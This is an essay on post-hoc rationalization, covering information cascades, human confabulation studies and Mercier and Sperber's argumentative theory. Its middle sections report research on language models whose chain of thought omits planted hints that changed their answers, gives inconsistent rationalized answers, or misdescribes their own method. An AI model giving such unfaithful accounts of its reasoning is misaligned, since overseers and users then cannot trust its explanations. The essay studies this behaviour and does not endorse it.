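# Post-hoc rationalization and the informational value of shared explanations

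## What a stated reason can add to an observed decision

Post-hoc rationalization means giving a reason for a decision after reaching it on other grounds. Both people and language models do this. For example, a doctor may settle on a diagnosis because the patient resembles an earlier one, and then write a textbook argument for it in the notes. A colleague who takes over the case and has to choose a treatment would like to know what evidence led the doctor to the diagnosis. The written argument may be a poor guide to that evidence, but it may still be better than no explanation.

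In the simplest case, there are two people and one unknown fact, such as whether a drug works. Each person has a private signal, meaning evidence about the fact that the other lacks. The first person makes a decision. The second person then sees either the decision alone (action-only observation) or the decision with a rationale, also called an explanation, which is the set of reasons the first person states for it. The value of a rationale is what it adds to the second person's own decision beyond what they could learn from the action alone.

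### Information cascades

People who see only a decision may learn little about the information behind it. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who arrive one after another at two neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favor B, but the one person with a tip for A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner has a tip for B. It cancels the tip she infers from the first diner's choice, so she relies on the initial odds and goes to A too. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third diner learns nothing about her tip from her choice. He is therefore in the same position she was and also chooses A, as does everyone after him. If the second diner had followed her own tip, or mentioned it, everyone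 after her would have gone to B.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave the pattern its name. An information cascade is a run of decisions in which each person follows predecessors whatever their own signal, so that the actions reveal nothing new. In the simplest version people choose in turn whether to adopt or reject something, and both are equally likely to be right at the start. Suppose that each private signal is right 70 percent of the time. With the names that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, use in their survey of the field, it goes like this:

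- Ann has only her own signal and follows it, so her action reveals it completely. Say she adopts.
- Bob infers Ann's signal. If his own agrees, he adopts. If it disagrees, the two cancel and he tosses a coin.
- Carol sees two adoptions. Bob's may be the result of a coin toss, and after allowing for that she puts the chance that adopting is right at 75 percent. If her own signal favors rejecting, the figure drops to 57 percent. That is still above half, so she adopts either way.
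- Dan learns nothing from Carol's action. He is exactly where she was, and so is everyone behind him.

If each person's signal has accuracy p = 0.7, a cascade starts immediately after Bob 79 percent of the time. The long-run chance that the crowd has settled on the right choice is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], or 75 percent. A person who ignored everyone else would be right 70 percent of the time, so seeing a long line of earlier choices adds five percentage points. If people could also see all earlier signals, the eleventh person would be right 92 percent of the time, and later people would approach certainty.

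A truthful rationale supplies the missing signal. Suppose Carol says that her own evidence favored rejecting and that she adopted only because Ann and Bob had. Before consulting his own signal, Dan now puts the chance that adopting is right at 57 percent. If his signal is also negative, that chance falls to 36 percent and he rejects. Carol's remark has therefore broken the cascade. The same remark from the hundredth person in the line would have the same effect, because the imitators in between added no evidence.

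How much a rationale can add depends on how coarse the action is. A choice between adopting and rejecting reveals little of the evidence behind it. If Ann instead chooses how much to invest, and the amount changes with every small change in her evidence, her successors can usually infer her signal from it, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that cascades then do not form. Partial reasons also help much less than full ones. According to the same survey, people who discuss their reasons often leave out those they acquired from others, and in a version of the model where each person learns the private signal of only their immediate predecessor, wrong cascades still form and can last forever. Stated reasons can also be less credible than actions. The 1992 paper concentrated on visible actions partly because "actions speak louder than words", since Ann has to live with what she adopts but can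 say anything. The theory was about people, but researchers have begun to test it on groups of language models, as in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026).

### Faithful, informative and persuasive rationales

Carol's remark was honest and complete. Many rationales are neither, and it then matters which property of a rationale one is talking about.

- A rationale is faithful if it names what actually drove the decision.
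- It is informative if a reader who knows how it came about can form more accurate beliefs with it than with the action alone.
- It is persuasive if it moves a reader toward its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is right.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged NLP researchers to distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its persuasiveness, which they call "plausibility". They also described a hypothetical program whose explanations are informative but not faithful. The program answers questions and highlights the words that supposedly influenced its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answer, yet a user who trusts answers with the more plausible-looking highlights will make better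 decisions.

A less contrived case is the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that this text can be a valid proof without matching the computation that produced the answer. A reader who can check the proof still learns something about the question.

In a cascade, a stated reason can easily be faithful without being informative. If Carol says only "I adopted because Ann and Bob did", she is telling the truth, but Dan already knew it. If Bob admits that his signal disagreed with Ann's and that he tossed a coin, his explanation is informative but not persuasive, because it gives Carol good reason not to follow him.

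A rationale is troublesome when it persuades people but gives them no evidence about the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe programs that learn from human-written explanations to justify another model's output, with no guarantee that the justification reflects how that model works. If such a program writes an equally good case for every decision, right or wrong, its text is no evidence that a particular decision is right, but it may still convince people. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

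It also matters what an explanation is informative about. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures what an explanation adds by having other models predict how the explained model will answer altered versions of a question, first without the explanation and then with it. The rise in accuracy, called the simulatability gain, measures information about the model, while the doctor's colleague needs information about the patient. An explanation can provide one without the other. For example, a valid proof that the model never used may settle the question without helping to predict the model's next answer.

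### Why extra information should not hurt

The general argument that a rationale, however bad, cannot make its reader worse off goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one source of evidence more informative than another if a person using it can do at least as well in every decision problem as a person using the other. He proved that a source meets this definition whenever someone who doesn't know the truth can reproduce the other source from it by discarding parts or adding noise. For choices between two hypotheses he also proved the converse, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the equivalence to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

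An action with a rationale passes this test against the action alone, since one need only cover up the rationale. In symbols, let a be the action, r the rationale, θ the unknown fact, d the reader's decision and u the reader's payoff. Then

E[ max over d of E(u(d, θ) | a, r) ] ≥ E[ max over d of E(u(d, θ) | a) ].

The left side cannot be smaller because a reader who has both a and r can always choose the d they would have chosen from a alone. So extra information cannot lower the expected payoff of a Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability, if they know how the information came about and can ignore it. The ability to ignore it is called free disposal. The result holds on average over many cases, so even an ideal reader may still do worse after reading a particular rationale.

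It also applies to only one reader at a time. Suppose Ann's signal is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 percent of the time, and everyone knows this. Bob's signal can't outweigh hers, so he copies her, and so does everyone after him. The crowd is right 71 percent of the time, down from 75 percent when Ann's signal was only as accurate as the others. An equally accurate public announcement has the same effect. Nobody has made a mistake, but Ann's slightly better signal leads the people after her to stop using their own evidence sooner, so their choices stop revealing it. A published rationale could harm a group in this way even if every reader used it perfectly.

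### How a rationale can still do harm

A rationale can harm a single reader only if one of the conditions fails, most obviously when the reader misjudges how the rationale came about. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives a small example of such harm. A risky choice gains 20 if an unknown fact is favorable and loses 30 if it is not, while a safe choice pays 0. The risk is worth taking only if the chance of a favorable fact is above 60 percent. The reader starts at 50 percent, and good news arrives that should raise this to 56. A careful reader makes the safe choice, but one who overreacts and ends up at 62.5 percent takes the risk and loses 1.9 on average. A rationale could have the same effect if the adviser's recommendation warrants 56 percent and a fluent but empty argument raises the reader's estimate the rest of the way. For any reader who overreacts, there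 are decisions in which the loss has no upper limit.

A reader who distrusts a truthful rationale can do worse than if they had seen only the action. Whitmeyer cites earlier proofs that readers who revise their beliefs too little never end up worse off than if they had no information, but the reader of a rationale has already seen the action, and the guarantee doesn't hold against that baseline. In an example with the same payoffs and numbers adapted from Whitmeyer's, an action justifies a belief of either 0 or 75 percent, and a truthful rationale divides the 75 percent cases equally into strong ones (87.5 percent) and weak ones (62.5 percent). The risk is worth taking in both, so a Bayesian averages 5 with or without the rationale. A reader who moves only half as far as the evidence warrants treats 75 percent as 62.5 and correctly takes the risk when there is no rationale. When a rationale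 honestly admits that the evidence was on the weak side, the same reader treats 62.5 percent as 56 and declines, which lowers their average payoff from 5 to 4.6.

Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) show in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* that when someone turns beliefs into actions by a fixed rule, such as a regulator with a set threshold, more information never hurts if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of the belief. This means the expected loss at the current belief must never be lower than the average expected loss across the beliefs that more data could lead to. A rule that chooses the best action at every belief always meets this condition, but other rules may not.

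Free disposal can also fail. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, found that better-informed people could not ignore what they knew even when ignoring it would have earned them more. Trading in a market cut the bias by about half. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, paid students to predict how long someone else would take to solve a puzzle, up to a limit of ten minutes. The solvers took 422 seconds on average. Students who did not know the solution predicted 281 seconds, and those who did predicted 216. The informed students earned less, $1.46 against $1.77, though the difference was only marginally significant. Even so, when 53 other students could tie their pay to either type of predictor, 33 picked an informed one. These tasks show that free disposal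 can fail, but not how often it fails for rationales, because imagining not knowing something is harder than setting aside a weak argument.

Finally, a reader may count the same evidence more than once. This error, called persuasion bias, is strictly speaking another way of misjudging where a report came from, but it can happen even when every report is true. One signal that is right 70 percent of the time justifies 70 percent confidence. If three people each repeat Ann's reason and the reader takes them for independent witnesses, the reader's confidence rises to 93 percent. People can make the same error when they observe actions. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model in which people assume that each predecessor acted on a private signal alone, and the crowd grows very confident of a mistaken belief. Rationales may make the error worse, because an imitator who rewords a borrowed reason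 appears to have their own.

Three views of shared explanations start from different guesses about how often these conditions hold. The first is that exchanging reasons improves judgment, because reasons carry private signals that actions hide. The second is that many reasons are unfaithful but are still evidence for a reader who knows how they tend to arise. One can calculate how strong that evidence is for rationales that are faithful only part of the time. The third is that explanations persuade without informing, and that readers would often do better with the decision alone. Experiments can address the questions that divide these views: whether hearing a reason helps more than seeing the choice, whether experts gain from sharing reasons beyond their estimates, whether readers allow for omitted evidence, whether they can tell a good AI explanation from a bad one, and whether they take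 repetition for new evidence. Experiments can also test whether any of this changes when the reader is a language model, which might pick up another model's unstated biases along with its reasons.

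## How often people and language models give reasons that did not drive the decision

Proponents of all three views accept that people and language models sometimes give reasons that did not drive their decisions. It is hard to find out how often this happens because an observer rarely knows the true cause of a decision. Psychologists and AI researchers therefore supply a cause themselves, such as a product's place on a table or a hint in an exam question, and check whether the explanation mentions it.

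### Experiments on people

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passersby compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, chose the pair of the best quality and explained their choice. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

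In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the share of students who gave the answers the pairs hinted at (here the brand Tide) from 10 to 20 percent on average. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. People also credited things that had no effect. Students read a passage from a novel either with or without its description of a messy crib. The two versions had the same emotional impact, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said that it had increased the impact.

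Students who had not read the description predicted almost the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behavior with general theories about what influences people, and that an outside observer with the same theories could explain it just as well. If that were always true, a stated reason would carry no private information, because the listener could have guessed it.

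Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed immediately in 46 of 354 swapped rounds, or 13 percent. Counting everyone who later said they had noticed something raises the figure to 26 percent at most. Most of the others gave reasons for a choice that was not theirs, and some cited features that only the wrong face had. A few reasons still fitted the original choice, as when someone looking at a solemn face praised her smile.

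Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found the reasons for real and swapped choices equally detailed, emotional and confident, so a listener would have had little basis for telling them apart. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. These studies do not prove that people also invent the reasons for their real choices, because people may do so only when asked to explain a choice they did not make.

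The clearest single cases come from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the two hemispheres to treat epilepsy. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues showed one such patient a chicken claw, which only the left hemisphere could see, and a snow scene, which only the right could see. The patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked out a picture of a shovel. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not seen the snow scene. According to *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex*, when the experimenter asked about the shovel, the patient said it was for cleaning out the chicken coop. Such cases show that a person can sincerely invent a reason, but they come from a handful of patients. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) also cites growing evidence that the hemispheres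 are less isolated than in the classic account.

### How much people know about their own reasons

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their claim so that no evidence could refute it, and had defined causes so that subjects could not know them. They also found that several supporting studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalyzed one of these studies, by Nisbett and Bellows, they found that people did have access to the causes of their judgments.

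Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, take up Smith and Miller's objection to the stockings study. Shoppers usually look at items one at a time from left to right. If the stockings are identical, a shopper who compares each pair with the one before and prefers the newer pair if it is no worse will always choose the right-most pair. Such a shopper is comparing quality, so "quality" is a correct answer and position has no direct influence. Newell and Shanks compare the study's original interpretation to claiming that someone who viewed apartments from Monday to Thursday and took the last one was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

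This defense makes the shoppers' reason faithful but not useful to anyone else. A friend who hears that the right-hand pair is better made learns something false about the stockings. The shopper would have had to describe the rule to avoid misleading the friend. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection differently, arguing that the stockings study tests whether people know the causes of their decisions, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. That may be a sound defense of introspection, but the next decision-maker still needs to know the causes.

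People often do know more about their own decisions than outsiders do, which is a more serious problem for Nisbett and Wilson. Newell and Shanks cite several later studies in which people explained or predicted their own responses better than observers could. In one experiment they review, doctors decided whether to prescribe a drug for each of 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw twelve charts, including their own, each showing how strongly one doctor's decisions had depended on factors such as age and cholesterol. The doctors then picked the three charts they thought best matched their own decisions. Their own chart was among the three 48 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

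Other studies compare the weight people say they give each factor with the weight a statistical model infers from their choices. A 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers found a correlation of only 0.34. Newell and Shanks suspect that such figures are low partly because researchers often ask for the weights only once, after hundreds of judgments. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, correlations between weights obtained by different methods usually fall between 0.40 and 0.70. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found average correlations from 0.57 to 0.86. Between a third and a half of their participants also identified their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times the share expected by chance. A group of decision scientists had expected people to know much less about their own weights.

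Despite these objections, it still seems true that people overlook incidental influences and can sound the same explaining a choice they never made as explaining one they did. But when they deliberately weigh known attributes, their reasons contain a good deal of accurate information about the decision. The experiments don't show how often everyday reasons are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, although they add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports.

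### The hint test for language models

With the stockings, nobody can tell which of the 52 people would have chosen differently had the pairs been in another order. Researchers can ask a language model the same question with and without a cue, and see which answers change. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on multiple-choice questions in four steps:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
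2. It answers the same question with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the case counts as influenced. All other cases drop out.
4. A classifier, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers for which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

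*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position and wrote detailed arguments for it that did not mention the ordering. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent.

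In 2025 Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used six kinds of hints to test two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

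Young adapted the six hints for 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found higher rates of acknowledgment. A written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. It also varied with the kind of hint and the classifier used to detect acknowledgment. The table gives the percentage of influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledged each kind of hint, according to two classifiers. One is the language model Claude Sonnet 4, and the other searches for telltale phrases and sends the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

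| What the hint tells the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor favors this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4 | 88.4 |

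The gap for the professor's opinion is large partly because the two tests use different definitions. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the argument depends on the professor. A text that mentions the professor's view but argues for the same answer on other grounds passes the phrase search and can fail Claude Sonnet 4's test. Even a passing mention is useful to someone who reads the explanation before making their own decision, because it alerts them to a possible influence.

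DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice the figure that Anthropic reported. Young suggests that the score was higher because the test used more explicit hints and defined acknowledgment more broadly, and because the model may have been updated. Since the results depend so much on the wording of the hints and on the judge, neither figure is a fixed property of the model, and both are poor guides to newer models.

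The rates also exclude cases in which the hint had no effect. The models Young tested failed to acknowledge an influential hint in 3,115 cases, about 10 percent of all runs with a written hint. In some of these cases, the model may have switched to the hinted answer by chance and had nothing to acknowledge. But the hints were unusual in always pointing to a wrong answer. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

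### Ordinary questions without hints

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues in the prompts. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer must be yes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because they are in different hemispheres. When the researchers reversed the question, the model dropped that argument and answered no again, claiming that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It gave that wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts.

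Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general leaning toward yes or no on that type of question. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. Reasoning models had much lower rates, at 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

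Claude 3.7 Sonnet can fail to mention 75 percent of influential hints and still have almost no unfaithful pairs, because the two tests measure different things. The hint test takes cases in which a hint has already changed the answer and measures how often the model fails to mention it. Arcuschin and colleagues count how often strong inconsistencies occur among ordinary factual comparisons. Their figure is a better guide to how often a reader will encounter such inconsistencies, but it misses any bias that affects both versions of a question equally.

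Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the inconsistencies may also arise without rationalization, since a change of wording could lead a model to recall different facts and base its answer on them. They think rationalization is more likely, partly because models sometimes kept the facts the same for one version of a question and altered them for the other, and partly because the researchers found traces of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began.

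### What "unfaithful" means

Researchers read these results differently, partly because they set different standards for a faithful explanation. Barez and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which the steps in a chain of thought must be sound, influence the answer, and include all the relevant causes. A chain of thought that omits even one hint that influenced the answer is therefore unfaithful. They don't require it to match the model's internal computation step for step, and they still consider an unfaithful chain of thought useful for communication and for checking the model's work.

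Researchers also disagree about whether post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen et al., 2025) treats it as one of two main kinds of unfaithfulness, the other being steps that look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) says that reasoning can be post-hoc and still faithful. For example, a model may work out an answer internally and then write an explanation that comes too late to influence the answer but accurately tells a reader how the model reached it.

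The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that nobody knows how a language model really reaches an answer, so researchers use an easier test of whether the answer depends on anything besides the written chain of thought (CoT). A model can fail this test even if it describes its reasoning accurately, or pass it even if its real reasons are hidden in the wording. The essay adds that people leave out many influences when they explain a decision, and that nobody expects otherwise.

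It is especially critical of experiments in which researchers insert mistakes into a chain of thought and check whether the model's answer reflects them. It compares this to a machine that takes over your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then lets you finish a sentence about the main language of Paris. If you truthfully say "French", the experimenter counts you as unfaithful.

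That criticism does not apply to the hint test, which leaves the model's text unchanged. The comparison with human omissions does apply, but it is weaker than it seems, because the hint changed the answer and so was more than one of countless background influences. A reader who has already heard the professor's opinion and doesn't know the model is repeating it will count that opinion twice.

An explanation that leaves out the hint can still be informative. Suppose a model finds two options about equally plausible, writes down sound considerations for each, and chooses between them because of the professor's opinion. The hint test counts the text as unfaithful if it omits the professor, even though everything in it is true and most of it influenced the answer. Many of the cases the test counts are probably this close, because it only counts questions on which a hint could change the answer.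 Following a hint also takes no written reasoning, so the results may not carry over to problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps. Researchers need other measures, such as the simulatability gain, to find out how much a reader can learn from the rest of the text. They also need other methods to find influences that nobody thought to plant, and have begun to automate that search.

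Some apparent unfaithfulness comes from how researchers read the text. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared the move each one decided on in writing with the move it made. When a simple program picked the decision out of the free text, the two moves differed 22 to 26 percent of the time. The program had often picked out a move that the model had considered and rejected. When the models had to label their decision, the two moves differed less than 2 percent of the time.

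Wang did find a gap earlier in the process. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes estimated its chance of winning reasonably well and stated the correct rule for when to raise, but then played more cautiously than the rule required. Instructing the model to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions. In such cases the reasoning did not lead to the move but was better than it. A reader who applied the stated rule to the stated numbers would often have made the right play, while one who saw only the move and copied it would have repeated the mistake.

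### Reasons written before and after the decision

The shoppers explained their choice after making it, so the explanation cannot have influenced which stockings they picked. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it. A language model writes text piece by piece, each depending on the text before it, so it can use the result of an early step in a later one. The essay on unfaithfulness points out that models normally gain nothing from writing a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which suggests that the content matters and not just the extra computation.

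Lanham and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can be post-hoc even though it comes before the answer. They test for this by cutting off the chain of thought after each sentence and asking for the answer. If the answer stops changing after a certain sentence, the remaining sentences probably did not contribute to it. On easy questions, a model may not need the written reasoning, which makes its chain of thought more like a person's explanation after the fact.

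The explanation a model gives with its final answer is even closer to the human case, because the model writes it after the reasoning. Young searched the reasoning and the final answer for words that referred to the hint. In cases where the hint influenced the answer, such words appeared in the reasoning about 87.5 percent of the time on average, but in the final answer only 28.6 percent of the time. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. These are rough keyword counts, but they suggest that a reader who sees only the final answer misses most acknowledgments of the hint.

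A model can also misdescribe its own method when asked about it afterwards. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the sum while others worked out the exact digits. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

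## The view that exchanging reasons improves judgment

Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition, which it had not used, but the method is correct and anyone can follow it to check the answer. People who hold the first view of shared explanations think many human reasons are useful in the same way. Listeners can judge an argument on its merits, so they can learn from it even if it played no part in the speaker's decision.

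### The argumentative theory of reasoning

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber developed the best-known version of this view, the argumentative theory of reasoning. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they argue that reasoning does poorly what it is usually thought to have evolved to do, which is to help individuals correct their intuitions and make better decisions. People fail simple logic problems and look mainly for arguments that support what they already believe. When they reason about an intuition, they tend to rationalize it.

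Mercier and Sperber propose that reasoning evolved mainly for communication. Listeners can partly protect themselves from false claims by believing only speakers they trust on the topic, but then they also reject true claims from everyone else. A speaker they don't trust can still convince them with an argument, by offering premises they already accept and showing that it would be inconsistent to accept these and reject the conclusion. According to the theory, reasoning is the ability to produce such arguments and to evaluate other people's.

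The theory explains some apparent defects of reasoning. A speaker who wants to convince someone has little reason to look for counterarguments, so the theory predicts one-sided arguments, which psychologists usually attribute to confirmation bias. The speaker also saves effort by starting with an easy argument and looking for a better one only if the listener objects. The listener, who does not want to be misled, corrects the speaker. When two people disagree, each can look for arguments on one side, so together they cover both.

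In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber give as much weight to justification as to argument. They accept that people usually construct the reasons for their past behavior after the fact, but think these reasons still help others know what to expect from them. For example, a manager who says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience commits herself to that standard, and will find it awkward to hire someone with even less experience, even if something else caused the rejection.

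Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, agrees that people often construct arguments for answers they reached intuitively, and that reasoning may have evolved for argument. He thinks it has since also come to support reflective thought and important decisions. The value of shared reasons depends on whether listeners can tell good arguments from bad ones, whoever is right about evolution.

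### Why the speaker's real reason may not matter

If Carol tells Dan that her own test of a product went badly, he has to take her word for it. Her remark is testimony about a private signal, and it is only as reliable as her honesty and memory. If she instead points out that two favorable reviews describe the same test, she is giving an argument that Dan can check by reading the reviews. The argument is just as good if she thought of it a minute ago to defend a decision she made on a whim.

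Mercier and Sperber (2019) repeat a classic observation that a competent audience finds a mathematical proof equally convincing whether a scoundrel or a paragon of honesty presents it. They predict that a speaker's standing affects how hard people try to understand an argument, but not what they conclude for a given amount of effort. In an experiment they cite, people read equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments.

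### Reasoning puzzles in groups

The main evidence for the theory comes from puzzles that most people get wrong on their own. In one version of the Wason selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other." The right answer is E and 7, because either card could pair a vowel with an odd number, which would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but the 4 cannot break the rule, which also allows an even number behind a consonant.

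In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave college students the Wason selection task. Of those who worked alone, 9 percent solved it, compared with 75 percent of the groups. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins", meaning that once one member understands the problem, the group adopts that member's answer. Mercier and Sperber point out that, in transcripts, most people changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong. Some groups solve problems that none of their members had solved alone, by combining the correct parts of several wrong answers.

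People can also improve their judgment without discussion. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007), people learned as much about the selection task from competitive auctions as from face-to-face discussion. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to pooled information and feedback from the payoffs. Their result also shows that people can learn from rivals, whereas *Natural born arguers*, a summary of the theory for educators, describes argumentation as essentially cooperative.

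### Arguments and confidence

To test whether groups do well simply by following whoever sounds most certain, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, used printed arguments that did not indicate the writer's confidence. They gave 42 students in Paris three problems such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct one is 5. After answering, each student read an argument by an earlier participant. Students switched answers in 18 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and read an argument for the right answer, and in none of the 35 cases where they were right and read an argument for the wrong one.

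In a larger online experiment, participants read that Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. They had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that one cannot tell, because Linda's status is unknown. Reading one argument changed the minds of 65 of the 166 people who had given this wrong answer, and 62 of those 65 could then explain the right one. People who had been very sure of the wrong answer were as likely to switch as the others. None of the 19 people who had been right changed their minds.

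The researchers then reworded the puzzle so that "cannot be determined" was correct and the same argument was no longer valid. The argument misled only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly. This is good evidence that people were responding to the logic, since an argument that persuaded only through its style should have persuaded people in both versions.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier also had students solve the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share of correct answers rose from 22 to 63 percent. In all 11 analyzed groups where at least one member had solved it alone, every member adopted the right answer. In five of these groups, one student convinced others who had all chosen the same wrong answer. The analysis left out a group that understood the logic but rejected the standard answer on the grounds that widowed people may count as neither married nor unmarried.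 Of the 55 students whose groups found the answer, 31 then solved two similar puzzles alone, so many of them had learned the reasoning as well as the answer.

### Judging one's own arguments

The theory also predicts that people are stricter with other people's arguments than with their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, using the choice-blindness trick from the experiments on faces and jam. They had 237 people solve five logic problems and write a reason for each answer. The participants then saw each problem again with an answer and argument from "another participant", and could change their own answer. For one problem, the argument was really their own, and the researchers told participants that they had originally given a different answer.

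About half the participants later said they had noticed the switch. Of the rest, 56 percent rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 percent of their arguments for wrong answers and 41 percent of those for right answers. The figures in a second experiment with 174 people were similar, at 69 and 43 percent. In that experiment, people first gave a quick answer, which they could change when they wrote a justification for it. Few changed it, and they gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones. So writing down their reasons did not help them find their mistakes, but reading those reasons did when they believed a stranger had written them.

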